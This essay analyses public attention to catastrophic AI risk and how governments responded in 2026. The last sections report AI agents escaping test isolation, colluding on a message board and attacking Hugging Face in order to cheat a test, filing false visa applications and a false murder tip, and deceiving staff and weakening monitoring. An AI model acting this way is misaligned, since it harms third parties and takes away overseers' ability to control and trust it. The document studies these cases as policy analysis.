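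Theusch is one man, but his answer suggests a kind of neglect that the theories of disbelief don't cover. A person who thinks disaster is possible but sees no way to prevent it has no reason to put it high on a list of issues. More warnings would do little to change that, though a believable plan for reducing the danger might do more.

Jain's poll came before the Hugging Face attack, so it can't show whether AI now ranks high enough to change votes. He and his colleagues expected opinion to move quickly once people saw AI's effects in their own lives. For example, voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI had already spread furthest.

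### How firmly people hold their views

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience believed at the start and end of the event.

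About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. The average is more informative, because the median could only move by whole ranges. It rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

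The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it. The share of the whole group who felt very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17 per cent before the event to 28 per cent afterwards.

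Newcomers didn't resist the argument, which suggests that strangeness alone isn't enough to make people reject it. But people who found the book's title absurd probably didn't attend, and the audience was already far more worried than AI researchers. Some may also have felt expected to give a higher answer after hearing Soares, who gave the talk and helped run the survey. Nobody followed them up, so we don't know whether their new estimates lasted. The results are consistent with an hour of argument shifting opinions, at least among people willing to listen.

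Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a much larger group, though with weaker material, in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about its present harms, and others about its benefits. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, the headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms such as bias and job losses. In every case, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

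Hoes and Gilardi's finding is good evidence against the charge that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing problems. It also counts against the idea that people shut out reminders of death, since headlines about human extinction did increase their concern. But a survey respondent can be very worried about ten issues at once, whereas a voter asked to name the top two must leave out the other eight. The finding does not show that people can spread attention or money across issues as easily as worry.

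### Extinction, jobs or children?

Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups that want the public to demand stronger rules on AI. They argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children and stop leading with extinction. To test this, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on 20–21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and its best rank in any age group was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

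The method ranks messages well because it forces people to choose, but it cannot show how many people a message would move to act. Suppose nine people in ten find a message about extinction unconvincing and the tenth joins a campaign because of it. The message would score badly and still produce more campaigners than one that everybody mildly liked. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that people already working on AI safety are unusual in having responded to warnings of death, but most movements begin with unusual people.

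Nobody in the test signed a petition or wrote to a politician. The researchers' focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Internet searches are closer to behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the warnings of 2023 and later. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until August 2025, when news spread that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. That fits the availability heuristic closely, as parents can imagine losing a child. But this is a single episode, and all of this evidence predates the 2026 attacks by AI agents, which provided some concrete examples of the larger danger.

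One historical exception is the American television film *The Day After* (1983), which affected public opinion about nuclear war even though no country had ever fought a full-scale one. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the audience knew about Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. They may be right, but their reply makes the theory harder to test, because almost any successful warning will resemble some earlier event.

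Campaigners who take the advice also risk winning laws that do little to prevent a catastrophe, and message tests cannot detect this problem. For example, parents angry about chatbots may win a law that protects children from them. That law could strengthen regulators in general, but it might do nothing about a model that can break out of its test environment.

### Neglect among people who accept the risk

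Even people who know exactly how dangerous something is may respond badly. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, removed disbelief as a factor by telling people the odds. In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters. They learned each disaster's probability and how much spending the full $100 million on it would lower that probability. Their goal was to maximize the chance that none of the three happened.

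Humanity has to survive every disaster, so its overall chance is a product:

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here s is the chance of surviving a disaster if nobody spends anything on it, v is the money spent, and a is how much each dollar raises that chance. The next dollar does the most good where a is large compared with the current chance of survival. Many people find it surprising that a low chance of survival is therefore a reason to spend more. Suppose humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one disaster and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 to 9 gives a 3.6 per cent chance of surviving both, while raising the 40 to 80 gives 3.2 per cent.

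Participants spread their money more evenly than they should have. They noticed where money would help most, but gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the choices and found a weight of 0.97 on survival odds, compared with 3.63 for the best possible choices. The weight on how much money would help was much closer to optimal, at 2.39 compared with 2.98. Rewording the problem to stress the chance of survival did not remove the error.

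If AI is the most dangerous of several threats, this suggests that people will give it too small a share of resources even after they accept the odds. How much that matters depends on the size of the AI risk. Ord estimates a 10 per cent risk from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics. On those figures, cutting the AI risk by one point is worth only about 8 per cent more than cutting the pandemic risk by one point, so ignoring the difference does little harm. For someone who puts the AI risk at 50 per cent, like the typical member of the Harvard audience, cutting the AI risk by one point is worth nearly twice as much as the same cut in pandemic risk.

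Spreading money across programmes is also more sensible in practice than in the experiment. Elga and colleagues assumed that every dollar spent against a disaster does as much good as the one before. Real programmes usually fund their best projects first, which is a reason to put some money into each. Real officials also don't have the exact odds that the participants were given.

### Investors and officials

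Investors' behaviour might be a better guide to belief than a poll, because they have money at stake and good reason to study AI closely. On 10 September, Peck (2026) wrote in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that they were not worried about an apocalypse. Four days later, on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, AI shares fell around the world. But the analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* were worried about lower spending on AI and about who would pay for the data centres.

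Chip shares had fallen by nearly 6 per cent by the close of trading, but Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each gained at least 2 per cent and cybersecurity companies rose sharply. In Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown, but Wall Street Keeps on*, one investment executive called any fall in AI shares "simply a buying opportunity". Mint's *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reported that some investors were starting to consider that AI might be both highly capable and deeply dangerous.

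None of this shows that investors think extinction is impossible. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. Selling AI shares and holding cash would not help, because the investor would not be alive to use the cash. It makes more sense to choose investments for the 90 per cent of cases in which people survive. Share prices can reflect dangers that investors would survive, which may be why the cybersecurity companies did so well.

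Interest rates are better evidence of what people expect. People who expected to die soon, or to become much richer soon, would save less and borrow more, which should push rates up. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued from the low long-term rates of the time that markets expected neither. Borrowing costs had reached multi-year highs by September 2026, but AI companies were borrowing huge sums to build data centres, which also pushes rates up, so the higher rates are weak evidence about anyone's expectations of survival.

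Much less is known about officials. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision-making tests to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found them at least as prone as other people to several common errors. For example, the politicians were more attached to existing policies and more willing to keep investing in a failing project. This attachment could delay precautions against AI, but the tests did not cover rare catastrophes.

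Politicians' public statements are an unreliable guide to their beliefs. On 14 September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience, "The AI will not be taking over." He called the idea a hoax. By 20 November, after the technology outages, his tone had changed, as the availability heuristic would predict for someone who had dismissed forecasts and then saw things go wrong. But his beliefs may not have changed, since he also had a stock market to reassure in September and an agreement with Xi to announce in November.

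## Has attention to AI risk faded since ChatGPT?

A worried public puts little pressure on governments if it soon turns to something else. The American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that this happens to most domestic "crises", whether or not the problem itself is improving. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. Experts and campaigners are alarmed, but most people have not noticed the problem.
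2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another problem takes its place.
5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes from the second stage often survive.

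Downs wrote soon after the first Earth Day in 1970, when concern about the environment was rising (Gupta, 2015). The fifth stage of his theory allows interest to return at any time, which makes the theory hard to refute.

### Is AI the kind of problem that fades?

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the whole cycle if it had three traits. The first is that most people do not suffer from it. Simonpoli (2023) applies this to racism, since the majority does not suffer from it and so is not constantly reminded of it. An AI catastrophe has this trait in an extreme form, since nobody has suffered one. But everyone is a potential victim. Downs expected concern about the environment to fade unusually slowly, partly because pollution threatened almost everyone, though people could also see and smell it.

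The second trait is that the arrangements causing the problem benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI companies and their investors are a powerful minority, but it is less clear that most people feel they benefit. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, surveyed five countries in 2025, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that only 31 per cent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the foundation's announcement of the results, reports that people also doubted that the large AI companies had the public's interests at heart. This distrust could prolong concern about AI. Downs thought the environment stayed in view partly because people could blame pollution on a few rich and powerful villains.

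The third trait is that the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. Downs's example was racism, which Americans paid attention to while television showed riots in their cities and lost interest in as the riots died down. AI is still exciting, but warnings of extinction may not be after people have heard them for several years. Remedies such as audits and incident reports are even less exciting.

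Attention to AI as a whole therefore seems unlikely to fade soon. Attention to its catastrophic risks fades more easily, because it depends on events that make the danger vivid.

### What people searched for and legislators discussed

Attention to AI in general kept growing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26 per cent in December 2022 to 47 per cent in June 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. American states passed 49 laws on AI in 2023 and 131 in 2024. But these counts don't distinguish debates about fake videos from debates about extinction.

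Searches about catastrophe followed a different course. Trippenbach and colleagues graphed worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, that November had little effect. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a much larger jump in searches for "AI suicide", so news about chatbots and teenagers probably caused it. Search interest in AI extinction grew over the whole period, but from a very low base.

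Google scales each line in these graphs to the highest point on the chart and does not publish the number of searches. A term with a steady 1,000 searches a week would look large beside one that peaked at 1,200 and almost invisible beside one that peaked at 100,000. Searches for "AI regulation" may look close to zero partly because they share a chart with "AI suicide". People worried about AI may also search for other terms, or read the news without searching.

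Officials seem to have talked less about catastrophe between 2023 and 2025, while legislators and the public heard more and more about AI. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, but France called its successor in February 2025 the "AI Action Summit". The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month.

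The risk of AI catastrophe returned to the news in the summer and autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and company leaders called for a slowdown. The presidents of the United States and China discussed superintelligence at two summits. Most Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos in September had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. This is good evidence that attention surged, but it does not measure how much coverage there was or how it compared with 2023.

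The second surge probably reached more ordinary people than the first. On 14 April 2023, three weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults. *Effective AI Outreach* quotes its estimate that 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, and that fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot. Only 9 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The alarm of spring 2023 may have been mostly among journalists, researchers and officials. If so, the wider public's interest was too low to fade much.

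### Did fear of losing control fall by half?

Polls that repeat the same question seem to give conflicting results on whether concern then fell. In October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos found that 62 per cent of American voters thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025. But according to campaigners citing the Seismic Foundation, concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years.

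The trend in the second claim is probably not real, though it would be strong evidence for Downs if it were. Seismic interviewed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Showing a two-year fall to that date would require a figure from 2023, but Seismic mentions no earlier survey and no change in concern about loss of control in its announcement of the 2025 results. The only 67 per cent figure in the announcement is the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI.

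Two of Seismic's own staff also contradict the claim. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala wrote with their colleagues in November 2025 that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60 per cent. Their comparison is also imperfect, because the earlier figure comes from a 2023 British government survey that covered a different set of countries, but it does show that the people closest to the data saw no collapse in concern.

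Seismic's 2026 survey cannot show whether attention to AI risk has faded, because it covered Sweden and not the five countries surveyed a year earlier. Its partner, the Swedish think tank Futurion (2026), reports that Swedes viewed AI's effects more negatively than people in those five countries had. This difference between countries does not show that concern rose, and differences between unrelated surveys likewise do not show that it fell.

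The way pollsters group answers can produce an equally large false trend. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reported that 85 per cent of 1,509 American adults were concerned about this. The figure drops to 58 per cent without those who were only "somewhat" concerned, and to 31 per cent if only those who were "extremely" concerned are counted. Comparing the widest measure from one survey with the narrowest from another would therefore show a large fall in concern even if nobody had changed their mind.

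| Pollster | What it asked about | Results | Are the results comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025) | Yes: same question, American adults |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry about AI's effects | Higher in early 2025 than in spring 2023 | Yes, after adjusting each sample to match American adults |
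| Reuters/Ipsos | AI getting out of control and risking humanity's future | About the same in Aug 2025 and Oct 2026 (62%) | Mostly: both American, but the later figure is for voters and the earlier sample was of all adults |
| Seismic, as cited by campaigners | Loss of control | 67%, then 36% two years later | No: no matching pair of surveys supports it |

Rethink Priorities found a modest increase in worry. An American picked at random in early 2025 had a 57 to 59 per cent chance of being more worried than one picked in spring 2023, where 50 per cent would mean no change. Most people still worried only a little or not at all. Smaller and more recent surveys also found increases. *How America's Safety Concerns Shifted in Six Months*, from the commercial home security website SafeWise, reports that concern about AI rose from 54 per cent in August 2025 to 55.8 per cent in February 2026, a change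 too small to mean much. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll found that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and in education.

Of these series, only the Seismic figures show Americans becoming less worried about AI after 2023. In Pew's series, concern jumped by 14 points in the eight months around ChatGPT's rise and then hardly changed for two years. The Reuters/Ipsos question is the most directly about catastrophe. In May 2023, the same pollster used different wording and found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation.

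Downs's theory is about attention, so stable concern does not refute it. The flat Reuters/Ipsos figures are still rather surprising, since the summer of 2026 brought real attacks by AI agents and public warnings from the people who built them. If the 62 per cent figure is right, these events made people think about a danger they already believed in but persuaded few others. Because it is easy to agree that AI "could" get out of control, the question may also miss a shift from vague suspicion to real fear.

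### How well the record fits the cycle

Spring 2023 looks like Downs's second stage. ChatGPT made AI's progress vivid, prominent researchers warned of extinction, and governments responded with some optimism. By the end of the year Britain and the United States had announced safety institutes, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, and European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. This timing fits earlier American experience. The political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's cycle against the history of government organisations in different policy areas and found that governments reorganised most actively during or immediately after the peak of public concern.

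The next two years partly resemble the third and fourth stages. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after companies complained about its costs, and by the Paris summit in 2025 many governments were more interested in investment than in safety. AI models became far more capable, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed well below their 2023 peak, which supports Downs's main claim that attention does not follow real conditions.

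But the public did not go through these stages as he described. In his account, large numbers of people lose their enthusiasm for a solution when they learn what it would cost them. Most Americans had never been enthusiastic about a particular solution to AI risk, and the objections to cost came mainly from companies and politicians. Attention that might have gone to catastrophe went to other worries about AI, such as jobs and children's use of chatbots, rather than to an unrelated problem.

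Nisbet (2006) explains in more detail why coverage comes in waves, based on 25 years of American reporting on plant biotechnology. Coverage depends on where officials debate the issue, how hard interested groups lobby journalists, whether events make a good story, what else is in the news, and which journalists cover the issue. These factors help explain coverage in 2026 better than boredom and excitement alone. The argument about AI moved from expert meetings to presidential summits and an election campaign, which brought in political reporters as well as technology reporters. Events also made a good story, with rogue agents, resignations, and rival billionaires suddenly agreeing with one another.

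A second surge of attention does not by itself refute Downs. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, wrote that she had watched the media go through two full cycles of hype and backlash over the environment, and that the hype after the first Earth Day lasted almost a decade. By that standard, AI could be at the start of a long second wave, and the four years since ChatGPT are too short a time to judge.

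The cause of the second surge is a bigger problem for the theory. Attention rose in 2026 just after the danger became more concrete, so this time the public was responding to a change in real conditions. Downs's account seems to fit 2023 to 2025 fairly well but 2026 rather badly.

### What if AI keeps producing new events?

AI may hold attention because it keeps changing. AI companies regularly release models that can do something new, and some of those models then do something alarming, whereas poverty and pollution look much the same from month to month. Downs's third trait allows for this, since he thought riots had kept Americans interested in racism. But the riots subsided, while more capable AI could cause incidents more often.

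More incidents would not necessarily bring more attention, because people get used to them. Data breaches at large companies were once major news and now often pass with little notice. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about each of four AI incidents in 2027, and 500 about each of eight incidents in 2028. The total is 4,000 in both years, so attention looks steady, but coverage per incident has halved. To tell whether people are losing interest, researchers would need to compare coverage of similarly serious incidents.

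They would also need to choose their tests in advance, because Downs allows both stages of any length and later revivals, so almost any curve can be made to fit afterwards. For example, they could measure the average monthly number of news stories, searches and legislative debates about catastrophic AI risk in autumn 2026. A fall of more than 70% by the end of 2028 would support the cycle, provided that serious incidents had continued and no law or technical advance had made AI much safer. Without those conditions, attention might have fallen because the danger had, which would be a sensible response and not boredom.

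The cycle's prediction would fail only if attention stayed above 70 through a quiet period of at least six months. If attention stayed high only because there was a new attack every few weeks, the question would remain unsettled. These thresholds are arbitrary, but choosing them after the event would be worse.

The best single measure may be a question Gallup has used for decades, which asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. It measures salience directly. If the share naming AI rises and then holds in months when AI is out of the headlines, Downs will have been wrong about this issue. The November 2028 presidential election complicates the test because candidates could keep AI in the news or crowd it out, so the 2027 readings may be more informative than the last ones before the vote.

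## Can incidents short of catastrophe prompt action in time?

Attention to AI risk rose in 2026 after AI agents broke into real companies' systems. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls this kind of occurrence a focusing event. It is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the public learns of it at about the same time as policymakers. Oil spills are one of his examples. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months later.

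A focusing event does not produce a law by itself. John Kingdon, another American political scientist, argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready and the political mood is favourable. He called the short period when all three coincide a policy window. Advocates often prepare a proposal for years and then wait for a problem to attach it to, so the policy adopted during a window can be one that doesn't fit the problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks as an opportunity to do so, although the attackers were based mainly in Afghanistan.

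Because AI has caused no catastrophe, many people expect governments to do little about its risks until there is a warning shot, an AI incident that falls short of catastrophe but shows that one is possible.

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how strongly people will react. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects cases from other technologies, though AI Impacts, which published it, says it did not read all its sources thoroughly. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did too little harm to measure, yet no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. Covid-19 killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but by 2023 it had brought no significant change in policy on risky virus research. An incident's effect is also easy to overstate. Before the Three Mile Island accident, power companies had cancelled many planned reactors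 and safety rules were already tightening.

### Why there may be no fire alarm

Yudkowsky gave the classic reason to doubt that such incidents can prompt action in time in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He discusses an experiment, published by Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when two actors in the room ignored it. The students could all see the smoke, but they looked to the others to learn whether it was an emergency.

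A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving the building. Yudkowsky, quoted by AI Impacts, wrote that it creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". He thought nothing would do this for advanced AI, because experts would disagree until very late about what each advance meant. Even the people building a technology can badly misjudge how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

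In a passage that a reader quoted beneath Elmore's *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that whether an event is a warning depends on what people conclude from it. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster, so anyone inclined to dismiss the danger can treat the lack of harm as proof that there was no danger.

The statement that AI company employees published in July 2026 worked a little like a fire alarm. An employee who privately thought a slowdown might be necessary could see that more than a thousand others in the industry took the idea seriously. But nearly a quarter of those who signed on the first day withheld their names, and many of them probably still thought it risky to speak openly.

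### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company meant to keep the models isolated from the internet. Agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got around the controls meant to isolate them and began leaving messages for one another. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents used one improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

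The agents took control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They were trying to cheat on the test, but the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and stopped taking part.

OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several signs. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the staff who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI also had not applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

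Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) revealed five days later that its own models were responsible.

To bring about action, a warning shot seems to need eight qualities. The Hugging Face attack had only some of them:

| Quality | What it means | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The incident has to happen at all | It happened. |
| Timely | It comes early enough to prevent a catastrophe | Unknown, because nobody knows how much time is left. |
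| Visceral | People feel its force | Weak. Nobody died, and most people do not use Hugging Face. |
| Sudden | It comes as a shock and not as a slow worsening | Fairly strong, though the full details took another five weeks to emerge. |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Mixed. Researchers had long predicted such behaviour, but the number of agents working together was a surprise. |
| Attributed to AI | People accept that AI caused it | Strong. OpenAI confirmed it. |
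| Backlash | It makes people want less AI development, not more | Mixed. It brought calls for a slowdown and also for better cyber defences. |
| Response ready | Someone has a workable policy prepared | Weak. Proposals existed, but Congress had not agreed on one. |

If a terrorist used a chatbot to help design a virus, the harm could be horrifying, but investigators might never find out about the chatbot. Even if they did, governments might conclude that they needed better AI to develop vaccines. The Hugging Face attack did far less harm, but its cause was much clearer.

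### What happened next

Politicians reacted within days. By 23 July, members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic said at the time that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither company was stopping.

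Congress began asking questions in September. Kapko reported on 10 September that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation and called OpenAI's decisions "reckless" (*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). By the next day, senators from both parties had demanded information from the company (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

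OpenAI then made its largest concessions. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. By then, four people who paid for chatbots had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of breaking competition law by coordinating the slowdown.

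On 29 September the White House and six companies signed their voluntary accord. The same day, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". A Senate hearing on "Rogue AI" took place the next day, and Altman declined to attend (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley asked why AI companies shouldn't have to pay for the damage their systems cause.

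Anthropic revealed on 9 October that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had submitted a false tip about a murder in Philadelphia. On 20 October OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from both companies about recent incidents.

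Accounts differ on whether the White House required AI companies to disclose incidents immediately or only asked them to. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a digest from an Australian think tank, said the administration "now requires" it. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's summary, said only that it "called on" companies to do so. Both rely on reporting by Axios, and neither names a law that would let the government punish a company for not disclosing an incident. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents.

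In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to assess the causes quickly and advise Congress. But as of 4 December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could end up in a final law.

### What the attack caused, and what was already under way

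Some of these responses are easy to trace to the attack. OpenAI changed its security and monitoring because of it, Hawley opened his investigation into it, and the California lawsuit is about it. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two separate reasons for the company's August pause, the attack and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be exceptionally dangerous in cyberattacks. The company might have paused some work for the second reason alone.

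The link to the September decisions is weaker. OpenAI paused training again after its agents probed government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The July attack may have made OpenAI less willing to accept such failures. In Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), an unnamed source said the attack had started a broader change in thinking at the AI companies, but a single anonymous source is thin evidence. It is safer to attribute the autumn pauses to a series of incidents than to the first one.

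Other measures began before July. Axios reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. In June a Republican congressman, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill on the safety of frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In September 2026 California enacted laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, but legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025. The state's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, was already a year old.

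By early December 2026 the attack does not appear to have produced any binding rule for AI developers. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The same month, 20 governments and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Buza and Yönt Gökcen 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*), which is not a treaty. The pending court cases could still end in binding orders against OpenAI.

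The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips just 18 days after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive broke. It may have been preparing the rule already, and rivalry with China gave politicians another reason to support it. The department also already had legal powers over exports, so it didn't need to wait for Congress and, in Kingdon's terms, a solution was ready. No federal agency had similar powers over how OpenAI tests its models.

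### Do people explain incidents away?

Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, expects confusion after most AI incidents. She imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, many people have lost interest. She thinks an incident works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean and what to do next. ChatGPT led her to leave her job and campaign against AI because she had spent years thinking about what it would mean if a machine could hold a conversation.

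*If Anyone Builds It* is pessimistic for other reasons. AI models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and most people had dismissed it. After a disaster, companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and ask to build a better AI for defence, or say that the model failed because it was not intelligent enough.

The Hugging Face attack did not produce the confusion that Elmore predicted. The public knew the cause within five days, and OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. This was partly luck, because OpenAI had run the test, kept records and chosen to publish them. A criminal using a freely downloadable model would do none of this.

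The record better supports the charge that companies treat incidents as bugs. Most of OpenAI's remedies were tighter isolation, more monitoring and further training. The company also reports that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls can make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests. But the agents acted without orders when those safeguards were off, so the problem goes beyond one failure to switch them on, and a company that relies on safeguards has to remember to use them every time.

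If Anyone Builds It also questions whether AI companies can learn from failures as other engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. OpenAI's investigation found several conditions that made the attack more likely, but no fault as specific as those. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from that group. Agents also rarely gave up, and training had rewarded some of them for elaborate cheating.

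Some evidence supports the prediction that incidents lead to more use of AI for defence. OpenAI plans to use its own models to test its security continuously, and investors bought shares in cybersecurity companies in September. But restraint increased at the same time. A company can both pause training and buy better defences, so a country does not have to choose between restraint and defence.

More optimistic campaigners think people mainly need to notice the problem, and that incidents with little harm can be enough. In 2026 such incidents drew attention, led to a Senate hearing and contributed to costly pauses. In October Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a law requiring companies to tell anyone whose system a rogue agent has breached, a direct response to that year's events. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful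 about federal rules than a year earlier because of a more engaged public and new state laws.

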